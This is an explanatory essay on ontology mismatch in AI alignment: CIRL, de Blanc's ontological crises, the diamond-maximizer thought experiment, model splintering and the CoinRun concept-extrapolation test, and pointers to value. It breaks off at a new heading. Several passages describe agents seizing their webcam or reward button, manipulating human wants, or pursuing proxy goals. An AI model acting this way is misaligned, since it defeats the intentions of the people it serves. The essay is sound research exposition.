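# When a person and an AI model the world in different terms: consequences for defining alignment

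## Why a definition of alignment needs a shared set of outcomes

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. Much of its formal work borrows from decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should guide choices. On this approach, an AI system is aligned when it does as well as it can by some person's values, given the information it has. This assumes that the person's values and the system's information concern the same things, which is often true. But a person values health, friendship and honest dealing, and a system that has learned its own model of the world from data may have no variable for any of these, or may divide them up differently. Researchers call the variables and categories in such a model its ontology, and a difference of this kind an ontology mismatch. When there is a mismatch, the claim that the system is aligned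 may have no definite meaning.

### The vocabulary

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Employers delegate to employees in this way, and shareholders to managers. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) applies the terms to AI, with a human as the principal and the AI system as the agent.

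A world model is the set of variables, and the relations between them, that a mind or system uses to predict and plan. A commuter's world model includes the weather, the traffic and the time the bus takes, along with the relation that rain slows traffic. Rain on the window is an observable variable. Roadworks that the commuter infers from a late bus are a latent variable, meaning one that is inferred rather than observed directly. Most of what people care about is latent. *The Pointers Problem* gives trees, cars and other people's happiness as examples. We infer trees and cars from the light that reaches our eyes, and we can misjudge someone's happiness because people can smile while miserable.

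A utility function represents preferences as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show how far apart the three options are, but we can find out by offering the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and varying the chance of Cardiff until the lottery seems exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The lottery's expected utility is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability: 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam were 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be 4, so a utility is meaningful only relative to other utilities.

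A utility function also has a domain, the set of things it assigns numbers to. The traveller's function covers three cities and the lotteries between them, so it assigns no number to Dublin.

### The standard definition

Let $O$ be the set of possible outcomes, or outcome space, and let $U$ be the principal's utility function, which gives each outcome in $O$ a number. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation, and $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability, in the agent's model, that outcome $o$ follows if the agent acts on $\pi$. The expected utility of the policy is

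$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{o \in O} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

and the agent is aligned with the principal if no other policy open to it has a higher one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the view behind this formula as alignment by preference matching, in which serving one person consists in acting to satisfy her preferences, and questions whether preferences represent human values adequately. The difficulty here arises even for someone who grants that $U$ captures everything the principal values.

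Each term of the sum multiplies a probability by a utility, and both must belong to the same outcome. The agent assigns probabilities to the outcomes in its model, $O_A$, and the principal assigns utilities to the outcomes in theirs, $O_P$. The formula works if the two sets are the same. If they differ, the agent gives a probability to some outcome that has no utility, as happened with Dublin, and the sum is undefined rather than low or uncertain.

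What would repair it is a translation map, a rule $\phi$ that assigns each outcome in the agent's model to one in the principal's. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used such a map for an agent that replaces its own world model: first translate the new state into an old one, then apply the old utility function. Applied to a principal and an agent, this gives

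$$EU_\phi(\pi) = \sum_{s \in O_A} P(s \mid \pi)\, U(\phi(s))$$

Whether a policy is aligned depends on the policy, the utility function, the probabilities and the map, but the standard definition omits the map.

There are two obvious ways to try to avoid translating between the two models, but both have problems. One is to compute the expectation inside the principal's model, where $U$ is defined. The result would then include the principal's prediction errors, which a capable agent should improve on, and that model may be unable to represent some of the agent's actions. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not fit a premodern thinker's world model. The other option is to let $O$ be the set of complete physical states of the world, which both models roughly describe. But the principal's utility function does not take physical states as inputs. As the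 same essay points out, people had values before anyone knew what a quantum field was. Someone would still have to specify which physical states count as "my daughter is happy", and that specification is itself a translation map.

### How one well-known definition builds the assumption in

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is probably the clearest example of the assumption. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offered it as a "formal definition of the value alignment problem". An older technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function, a numerical score for states and actions, from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using it for alignment. A robot that adopted its owner's reward function would want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have it.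 The technique also assumes that the person acts efficiently and alone, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from her may do better to slow down and teach it.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes alignment as a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward. The game has a set $S$ of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. A parameter $\theta$ fixes what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$, but both players know the prior probability of each value. At each step, both players observe the current state, act, see each other's action, and receive the reward. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

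In an example from the paper, the state records how many paperclips and staples the human owns, and which round it is. The human makes two items. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1, so the robot's three options are worth $90\theta$, $90(1 - \theta)$ and 50. If the robot's average estimate of $\theta$ is 0.5, it should make 50 of each, because that is worth 50 and the other options are each worth 45. If the human's choice raises the estimate above 5/9, the robot should make only paperclips.

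So the robot is missing only one number. The game's set-up already gives it the category "paperclip" and the knowledge that the human counts the same objects as paperclips and cares only about paperclips and staples.

This restriction also makes the game easier to solve. Games in which two cooperating players hold different private information are extremely hard to solve in general, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a CIRL game reduces to a problem with one decision-maker. The number of hidden states in that problem is only the size of $S$ times the number of possible values of $\theta$. The reduction works because $\theta$ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. If the robot had its own state space, the proof would no longer apply as written.

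*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) still names CIRL, now ten years old, and the wider family of "assistance games" among its closest conceptual foundations. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) replaces the single reward with the combined utilities of a society's members and requires only an approximate world model. "Approximate" here refers to how accurately the model predicts, not to which states it contains. Definitions that use causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for decisions and utilities, also assume that the person and the AI use the same variables.

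### One patient and two translations

The missing map can matter a great deal, as a small example shows. The principal wants a patient to live, and assigns a utility of 1 to "alive" and 0 to "dead". The agent's model has no variable with those two values, only three states: healthy, brain-dead on a ventilator, and no heartbeat. The agent must choose between two treatment plans.

| | Healthy | Brain-dead on a ventilator | No heartbeat | Expected utility if the ventilated state counts as alive | Expected utility if it counts as dead |
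|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plan B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Plan A never leads to the ventilated state, so it scores 0.5 on either translation. Plan B scores 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 if that state counts as alive and 0.3 if it counts as dead. Even if every probability in the table is exactly right and the agent has no aim besides the principal's, the definition doesn't determine which plan is aligned, and better medical prediction would not change that.

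The map can also allow for degrees. If the ventilated state counts as alive to some degree $q$ between 0 and 1, plan B scores $0.3 + 0.6q$, which is higher than plan A's score when $q$ is above 1/3. Some philosophers hold a view of this kind. The entry *The Definition of Death* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one who calls death "a fuzzy set", with some conditions belonging fully to neither the living nor the dead.

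The example is close to a real case. According to that entry, the old test for death (no response, no breath, no pulse) relied on the brain, heart and lungs failing together. In the 1950s, mechanical ventilation made it possible for patients to keep a heartbeat after a brain injury that would once have killed them. In 1968, a Harvard Medical School committee proposed counting irreversible coma as death, but how to define death is still disputed.

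*The Extraordinary Case of Jahi McMath* (2021) describes a 13-year-old girl whom doctors in California declared brain-dead in December 2013, after complications from surgery. California issued a death certificate. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law has a religious exemption from brain-based criteria, and doctors there treated her as a living patient in a coma for four and a half years. The article argues that the diagnosis was wrong, but whether or not it was, she was legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey with the same diagnosis.

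The principal could look at a list of three states and assign a utility to the ventilated one, but she would be adding a new judgement to her utility function, which the definition treats as given. She would also need to understand the states, as de Blanc says of programmers who assign utilities by hand. Programmers usually understand an ontology they designed themselves, but may not understand one that an agent has learned from experience.

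### Four ways for the variables to come apart

In the patient's case, the principal's single variable, "alive or dead", splits into two in the agent's model, circulation and brain function, which can take different values. Splitting is often harmless, as when a model divides cars into petrol and electric for someone who wants a car and does not mind which. Splitting does harm when the finer states combine features that the principal never had to weigh against each other, because those features had always occurred together.

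A variable can also be missing from the agent's model. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a robot that makes coffee. Its owner picks a drink from a menu each morning, sometimes unwisely, and the robot learns to correct these mistakes. The owner also keeps to a weekly calorie budget, so they usually choose a rich drink and occasionally a lighter one. The robot does not observe the budget, so it comes to treat the lighter drinks as mistakes and eventually makes only rich ones. He shows that even with longer observation, a robot whose model lacks features its principal cares about keeps taking worse actions, with positive probability, indefinitely.

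In that analysis, "misaligned" has a definite meaning because the analyst has written down a complete list of features, including the budget, and can score the robot against it. Nobody has such a list outside a mathematical model.

The agent's model can also do the opposite of splitting and merge several of the principal's variables into one. For example, a hospital monitor might have a single state, "unresponsive", for both sleep and coma, while the principal gives sleep a utility of 1 and coma a utility of 0. If the model gives "unresponsive" a probability of 0.4, that state adds between 0 and 0.4 to the expected utility, depending on how much of that probability belongs to sleep. The principal's utilities are clear, but calculating the expected utility also requires the probability of sleep, which the agent's model can't provide because it doesn't distinguish sleep from coma.

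The last possibility is that the principal's variable refers to nothing. For example, a person may want a perpetual motion machine to run, or want ghosts to be happy. No state of an accurate model corresponds to "the machine runs". If we translate every state as "no such machine", all policies score the same and any agent counts as aligned in this respect. We could instead decide that the person really wanted cheap energy. That may be sensible, but it is a new decision about what she values, which her original utility function does not determine.

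### Disagreement about values or probabilities is a different problem

Two people may assign different utilities to the same states. Suppose one gives the ventilated state 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. Plan B then scores 0.84 for the first person and 0.42 for the second, while plan A scores 0.5 for both. Plan B is therefore aligned with the first person and plan A with the second, so "aligned" has a definite meaning for each of them even though they disagree about what to do.

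The line between choosing a translation map and disagreeing about values is less sharp than those numbers make it look. Some writers cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy hold that societies construct definitions of death for social purposes, and on that view choosing a translation map is itself a value judgement. They may well be right, but nobody has made that judgement yet, whereas people who disagree about values have already made theirs.

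For the same reason, ontology mismatch fits awkwardly into LaCroix's scheme, which sorts misalignment by objectives, information and principals. We can compare the agent's objective function with the principal's true objective only if both take the same inputs. The principal's problem is also more than a lack of information about the agent, since she could read every number in the table above and still not know how to score the middle column.

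A person and an AI can also disagree about probabilities while sharing the same set of outcomes. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) studies a human and an AI who start with different prior probabilities over the states of a task. They exchange messages until their expectations of a common objective, a function that gives each state a number from 0 to 1, differ by at most $\varepsilon$, with probability greater than $1 - \delta$. The paper proves that, for one task and two parties, the number of messages they need grows no faster than $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2 \delta^2)$, where $D$ is the number of states. Because $D$ can be enormous in real tasks, reaching agreement may take too long to be practical, but it is always possible in principle, however far apart the two begin.

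Nayebi presents the framework as more general than CIRL, and it is, in that it doesn't require the common prior that CIRL implicitly gives both players. But it still requires a common state space. Every message in the protocol assigns numbers to sets of states from that space, so a human and an AI with different lists of states could not interpret even the first message.

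## Goals that outlive the model they were written in, 2011–2016

Research on ontology mismatch began with a single agent whose model of the world changes. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits de Blanc with first defining the problem. In one example, programmers give an agent a model based on classical physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal is easy to write down. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The goal no longer assigns a value to any state in the agent's model, a situation de Blanc called an ontological crisis.

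The crisis has the same form as a mismatch between two minds. The utility function is defined only on the old model, which uses the programmers' terms, while the new model uses the agent's.

A goal about sensory inputs would survive a change of model, because the agent's sensors stay the same. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, has such a goal, since it maximizes the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because programmers care about what the agent does to the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that, and it comes from a system the agent may try to manipulate. He wanted the goal to be about the world, so he needed a way to transfer it from one model to the next.

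### How de Blanc's procedure builds the map

The procedure works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world enters a state, and the agent receives an observation that depends only on that state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

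The map $\phi$ again goes from new states to old ones, but here it gives each new state a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by these probabilities. De Blanc wanted the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. He also wanted the map between two models with nearly the same structure to be nearly one-to-one.

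To find such a map, he added a second one in the opposite direction, $\phi^{-1}$, which need not be an exact inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict what action $x$ does in the new model, translate the current state into the old model, apply $T_0^x$, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the answer should be close to what $T_1^x$ gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. The procedure therefore looks for the pair of maps that minimizes

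$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the two observation terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. This version follows the paper's verbal description.)

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$, it is $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when the two are identical. For matrices, the procedure sums the divergences of the columns.

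### The corridor

de Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

A simple search started from random values and kept making small improvements. It found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. The table shows the best map from ten runs and the utilities that follow from it. The last row applies the same map to the goal of standing on the third of the four squares, which the paper does not consider.

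| Square in the new model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding square in the old model | 1 | 2 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 3 | 4 |
| Utility if the goal was the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility if the goal was old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. This case is easy because only one square in each model produces the observation "right end", so the observation terms are enough to match them. The middle squares all look alike to the agent, so the map has to compromise between possible matches. Someone who wanted the agent on old square 3 might have meant "one step from the right end" or "two steps from the left end", which are different squares in the new corridor. The procedure gives the square that fits the first reading a utility of 1 and the other about a half, without considering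 why the person wanted the agent on square 3.

The map's predictions are also worse in the middle. An agent that moves right from new square 3 arrives on square 4, but simulating the move through the old model puts it on square 4 with a probability of only 0.36 and on square 5, the end of the corridor, with a probability of about 0.50. De Blanc's observation that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it is fair for the old squares, which all return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but new square 3 does so with a probability of only 0.276.

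### What the procedure leaves arbitrary

de Blanc described his method as ad hoc. It handles only finite models with fixed sets of actions and observations, and it becomes impractical when the models are large. Its result can also depend on where the search starts, which matters if different local optima send the same state to different values.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, by Peter de Blanc, measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a forum thread about the paper, one commenter asked why it uses this measure, since the result depends on which distribution counts as the true one. The paper treats each model's own matrices as true, but does not argue for this. It also gives errors about movement and errors about observation the same weight. Another commenter thought that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical questions that looking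 for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature".

I think the most important gap is that the utility function doesn't affect the choice of map. The formula contains only transitions and observations, so two people with opposite values would get the same $\phi$. This is reasonable if translation is purely factual. The ventilated patient would count as alive or dead depending on which old state behaves more like the new one, regardless of what the principal cares about in a life.

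### Does an agent ever abandon its ontology?

In October 2011, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong posted an informal typology of ontological crises, which is listed in *Ontological crisis*, a LessWrong index of forum posts. He asked what happens when an agent's goals can't be translated into its new model of the world. If the goals become completely scrambled, the agent might be unable to affect what it now values, and Armstrong rated the danger in that case as low. He thought the worst case was a new utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because people would find the change hard to notice.

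A commenter on that typology questioned whether the crisis would occur. If the designers write both the agent's prior (its initial probabilities for different hypotheses) and its utility function in a single ontology, learning only moves probability between hypotheses already in the prior, all of which use the original terms, so the agent can't abandon its ontology. If the prior is rich enough, the agent will model new evidence in the old terms; otherwise it will become increasingly confused. Its utility function still applies in either case, though perhaps no longer to what the designers had in mind.

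The objection is correct about agents of that kind. It shows that the agent in the corridor depends on something outside ordinary learning to replace one model with another. For practical use, de Blanc had a different design in mind. The agent would start with a probability distribution over many ontologies, and an automatic procedure would translate the goal into all of them before anyone switched the agent on. That agent could change ontologies by ordinary learning, but only to one that its programmers had included.

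For alignment, the objection only moves the problem from the agent to its programmers. The agent's expected utility is always defined, so the agent never has a crisis, but the goal it pursues no longer matches the programmers' goal.

### Maximizing diamond

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through an example of this. Arbital was a website for explaining and discussing AI safety, and Pärnpuu attributes the article to its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The task is to write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Yudkowsky chose diamond because it seems to have a crisp definition, with the amount measured by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four others. The program may use unlimited computing power, runs on a computer that nothing in the world can affect, and faces no rival agents. These assumptions remove most other difficulties, including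 the complexity of human values, so any that remain should come from the ontology.

Two problems remain. Yudkowsky calls one unknown substrate, meaning that we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons, and protons are made of quarks, but quarks may be made of something nobody has discovered. The other problem is unknown representation. Even if we knew exactly what a diamond was, we might not know how the agent's program stores information, so we might not be able to find diamonds in its model.

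AIXI-tl, a limited version of AIXI, shows why it is hard to work with an unknown representation. Its hypotheses are all the programs shorter than $l$ bits that run in less than time $t$. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and predicts what it will sense and what reward it will get. The agent gives more weight to programs that have predicted well. If it has a webcam, the programmers know that each prediction is a forecast of the webcam's next bits, but they have no similar way to interpret what happens inside the program.

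A program that predicts well presumably represents the environment somehow, but it could do so in almost any way. Yudkowsky's extreme example is a program that simulates a whole universe, in which a superintelligent civilization evolves and starts predicting the webcam's input. To count diamonds using this program, the utility function would have to find the civilization and decode its thoughts, and even that would work only if the civilization had already worked out how many diamonds there are. In the notation used earlier, $\phi$ translates from a list of the agent's states, but AIXI-tl provides only a sequence of predicted inputs. The programmers also can't solve the problem by having AIXI-tl maximize pictures of diamonds, because it could satisfy that goal by taking control of its own webcam.

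### An agent that cares only about fundamental carbon

An obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses that the programmers can read. Yudkowsky imagines programmers around 1900 who know about atoms but not about nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Every hypothesis represents carbon atoms as objects of type 6, each with a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function measures diamond by counting the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of type 6. The programmers supply a rule that connects each simulated universe to the agent's webcam. The agent uses the webcam's input to update the probabilities of its hypotheses, then takes the action with the greatest expected amount of diamond.

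This would work in a classical universe. In ours, the agent eventually sees the results of quantum experiments, which no universe of classical atoms produces directly. But a classical universe can contain a computer that simulates quantum physics. The simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is therefore an enormous computer made of classical atoms, which simulates a quantum world and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic comes to believe this, and tries to increase the amount of diamond in the supposed universe outside the computer. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what it would do, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our universe.

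Making the prior broader would not be enough to fix this. Suppose the agent can also consider quantum universes, but its utility function finds no type-6 objects in them and gives them all the same value $k$. Let $C$ be the set of classical hypotheses and $Q$ the rest, and let $U(h,a)$ be the expected amount of diamond under hypothesis $h$ if the agent takes action $a$. Then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{h \in C} P(h)\,U(h,a) + k \sum_{h \in Q} P(h)$$

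The second sum is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. An agent that is almost certain it lives in a quantum universe would still choose its actions based only on the remote possibility that it doesn't. It would make the same choices as an agent that gives quantum universes a probability of zero. This is why Yudkowsky describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

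The programmers wanted the agent to conclude, as a sensible person would, that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Redefining the terms of a utility function in this way, so that it keeps its intended meaning in a new model, is called utility rebinding. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's procedure is arguably a candidate, but it requires an explicit list of states for both models, which AIXI-tl's programs do not provide.

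Programmers today could avoid this failure by writing the definition in terms of protons and electrons, but quantum field theory is less than a century old and may not be the final theory. Yudkowsky also expected the representation problem to arise well before any new physics. An agent changes the input to its utility function as soon as it finds a more efficient way to store information about diamonds.

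### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Rebinding carbon to "nuclei with six protons" seems like common sense, but it decides whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14, which the original goal left open. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but is heavier because it has two more neutrons. The original goal treated carbon atoms as indivisible, so it didn't specify a number of neutrons. Carbon-14 counts if the new definition requires only six protons, but not if it also requires six neutrons.

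The answer hardly matters for diamonds, but Yudkowsky argues that the same problem arises with categories that do matter, such as whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of someone we should care a lot about. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once we learn that minds have parts, we can describe a creature with some of those parts but not others. Chimpanzees, for example, plan and show empathy, but have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. We could know every relevant fact about their brains and still have to decide how much they matter. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities is making that decision, whether or not they notice.

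This is good evidence that rebinding can't always be purely technical, but it doesn't show that every case involves a value judgement. After the discovery of the nucleus, a person who values diamonds has no reason to doubt that diamonds made of ordinary carbon-12 still count. Yudkowsky suggests finding a formal rule that carries the goal over to the clear cases, and having the agent identify the unclear ones and ask about them.

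Pärnpuu distinguishes changes in how finely a model describes the same environment, as when subatomic physics replaced atomic theory, from changes in context, as when a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and very insulting in another. He divides the first type into three kinds. In a simple reduction, each old term has a definition in the new vocabulary. In multiple realizability, many different arrangements can play the role of one old term. In incommensurability, the two vocabularies have no common measure. He argues that each of these changes needs its own method, and the diamond example supports him. Carbon-12 is close to a simple reduction, while personhood might be a case of multiple realizability, and a rule that handles the first might be useless for the second.

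### Models that the programmers can read

One research direction listed on Arbital is a "transparent prior", a space of hypotheses broad enough to describe almost any environment but written in a language whose categories people can find. A simple example is dynamic Bayesian networks, in which explicit causal links connect variables at one moment to variables at the next. In such a network, "the cause of this picture" refers to something definite, which it does not in an arbitrary program. The hope is that the best explanation of the evidence would already contain diamond as a category, say number 803,844, and people would then only have to identify it.

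The programmers could search for a category by its structure, looking for things made of six parts of one kind, six of another and six of a third, each bound to four similar things, and repeat the search whenever the model changed. Or they could show the agent labelled pictures of diamonds and ask for their common cause. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light that reached the camera and the geological pressure that formed the stone, so the pictures alone would not single out the diamond. Even with a transparent language, the categories would be hidden again, as they were in AIXI-atomic's giant computer, if the most natural way to describe the environment in such a network is to simulate some other program.

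The other direction is a multi-level map. Engineers think about wings when they design an aircraft and about atoms when they do chemistry, although they know that wings are made of atoms. An agent with such a map would have a concept of diamond as a hard, sparkling material, linked to a lower-level description in terms of carbon atoms. When it discovered nuclei, it could replace the lower description and keep the upper one, and a goal attached to the upper level would survive. This seems to me the more promising idea, because it is roughly how people keep valuing the same things after a scientific revolution. But when Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had proposed a way of doing probability theory with such maps, even for an agent with unlimited computing power. He suggested starting with only two levels.

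Diamonds returned in 2021, in a thought experiment about an AI that guards one in a vault.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments on the same page that the whole difficulty comes from a bad way of specifying goals. AIXI-atomic fails because its programmers wrote a definition of diamond directly into a fixed ontology. Christiano thought everyone already agreed that this approach was a dead end for real systems, and he thought this was almost as obvious for diamonds. The diamond example is so simple that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it.

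Christiano preferred indirect specification, in which the designers define what the agent should do through what it perceives and learns. Such an agent learns what "programmer" refers to from experience, much as a child learns what "dog" refers to. When it later discovers new physics, it can use the same learning process. It probably won't need to, because its beliefs about what programmers are will change along with its beliefs about physics, and will even help shape them, just as people who learn about quarks still believe in dogs. Six months later, Christiano still considered this a serious objection, and he reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently made the same one. He accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thought the diamond maximizer was a strange way to describe it.

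Yudkowsky's article gives a partial reply by considering an agent that is instructed to ask its programmers when it is unsure how to reinterpret its goal. "The programmers" is then a term in its goal system and needs rebinding like any other. An agent that had defined programmers as things made of carbon atoms might find none once it models the world as quantum fields. The designers could instead define them through sensory data, for example as whoever appears on a certain webcam, but that brings back the problems of goals about inputs and fails when the agent gets a new webcam. A more general definition has to identify the programmers within the agent's model, which raises the original difficulty again.

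Christiano's objection succeeds against hand-written definitions, and the reply about carbon-based programmers mostly shows what is wrong with such definitions. An agent that had learned what a programmer is would still recognize programmers after learning quantum mechanics. His proposal is weaker when the new model divides an old category. Suppose every programmer the agent has met was a living person who typed at a certain terminal, and it later encounters a stranger at that terminal, a retired programmer and an exact simulation of a programmer's brain. The examples it learned from don't cover these cases, so they fit several concepts of "programmer" that disagree about them.

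### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2020 with an approach that starts from this gap. In episode 18 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), he defined model splintering as what happens when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation. Sometimes there is only one reasonable way to extend it, as with energy before and after relativity, but sometimes there are several. For example, the everyday idea of temperature led both to a physical quantity and to the study of how warmth feels, and these can diverge.

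Armstrong's formal version represents a model as a set of features, a set of environments it covers, and probabilities that link the features. A refined model covers more environments or distinguishes them more finely. Some of its environments correspond to old ones through a map $q$, and there the new reward must agree with the old: $R^*(e) = R(q(e))$. This is de Blanc's composition, except that the new model can also contain environments that correspond to nothing in the old one, which the equation does not constrain. The reward function splinters when two natural extensions of it agree on all the old cases but disagree on some new ones.

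In one of Armstrong's examples, every object that the agent has seen is either a smooth red cube or a furry blue egg, and its reward is the number of red objects. Counting smooth objects would have given the same reward, but the two rules disagree about a furry red cube. A rule that counts every red object except that particular cube also fits the past perfectly. Armstrong excludes such unnatural rules by requiring simplicity, but he does not give a precise measure of it.

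His slides for a talk at the Topos Institute, a centre for applied mathematics, list several limits of the formalism. For example, improvements to a model's probabilities do not fit into it, and transitions between models are not so easy to understand. In the interview he said that the formalism is general enough to produce toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He thought that whether it works for human values was much more a question for experiments than for theory.

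Early experiments used images. In one, the training pictures showed smiling faces with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". The agent then saw pictures in which the words and expressions conflicted, and was meant to produce two candidate goals, one about the faces and one about the text. A simpler task used two handwritten digits, one above the other, which always matched in the labelled data. People see two features, the upper and lower digits, but any curve of either digit would also work as a feature. Armstrong concluded that the unlabelled data determine which distinctions are worth making. If the agent sees many pictures of a zero above a one, the useful candidates are "upper digit" and "lower digit".

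The most detailed published test uses the video game *CoinRun*. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels in which a coin always lay at the far right. They rewarded it only for getting the coin, so "get the coin" and "go right" were equivalent. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Their own system, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), had the same kind of training and then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. It compared these levels with its training data and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand side and getting the coin. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two. For the other version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the correct one, and the agent then trained on the new levels with that candidate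 as its reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, prudent version | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The standard agent did little better than the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. In the same situation, the ACE agent goes back for the coin, which is decent evidence that it had separated the two goals and was pursuing the intended one.

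ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and without a comparison agent trained on the true reward in those levels, we can't tell how many misses came from the wrong goal rather than lack of skill. The test covers only one game, and the result is hard for others to check because the algorithm is proprietary. Fortune (2023) reported that Aligned AI, the company Armstrong co-founded to develop the method, had raised $730,000 and had a patent pending. Armstrong told the magazine that the method had also made good progress with half as many examples, and that the goal was for a system to work out the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data.

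CoinRun is also a mild case of the original problem. Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum from a car in a new colour to a change of ontology, and CoinRun is near the car end. The coin looks the same in the new levels as in the old ones, and the person choosing between the two images could see which one showed what she wanted. The programmers of AIXI-atomic could not have chosen this way, because they would have had no image of a nucleus.

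Armstrong believes the harder cases may be easier to solve than they look. If an agent learns from videos of happy people, the goal that best fits its data is to produce more such videos. But he expects "actual people being happy" to be among the next-best candidates for any agent with a good model of the world, far ahead of stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He said in the same interview that he had not proved this.

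## What a person's values refer to: the pointers problem, 2017–2021

Even if "actual people being happy" is among an agent's candidate goals, as Armstrong expected, designers still have to get the agent to pursue it. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, has described this kind of task as finding a stable pointer to value. In programming, a pointer stores the address of some data rather than the data itself. Nobody can write out everything people value, so designers would have to give an AI something shorter that leads it to those values.

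Demski's first post on the subject dates from 2017, according to the references in *Embedded Agency*, an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. In the post, Demski distinguished two forms of wireheading, in which an agent interferes with the measure of its own success. In what Demski called the easy problem, an agent that tries to maximize its future reward has a reason to seize its reward button. Designers can remove that reason by having the agent score each plan with its present utility function, which puts no value on button presses. In the hard problem, an AI that is still learning what people want may find it easier to change their wants than to satisfy them.

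### Teaching an agent what a bridge is

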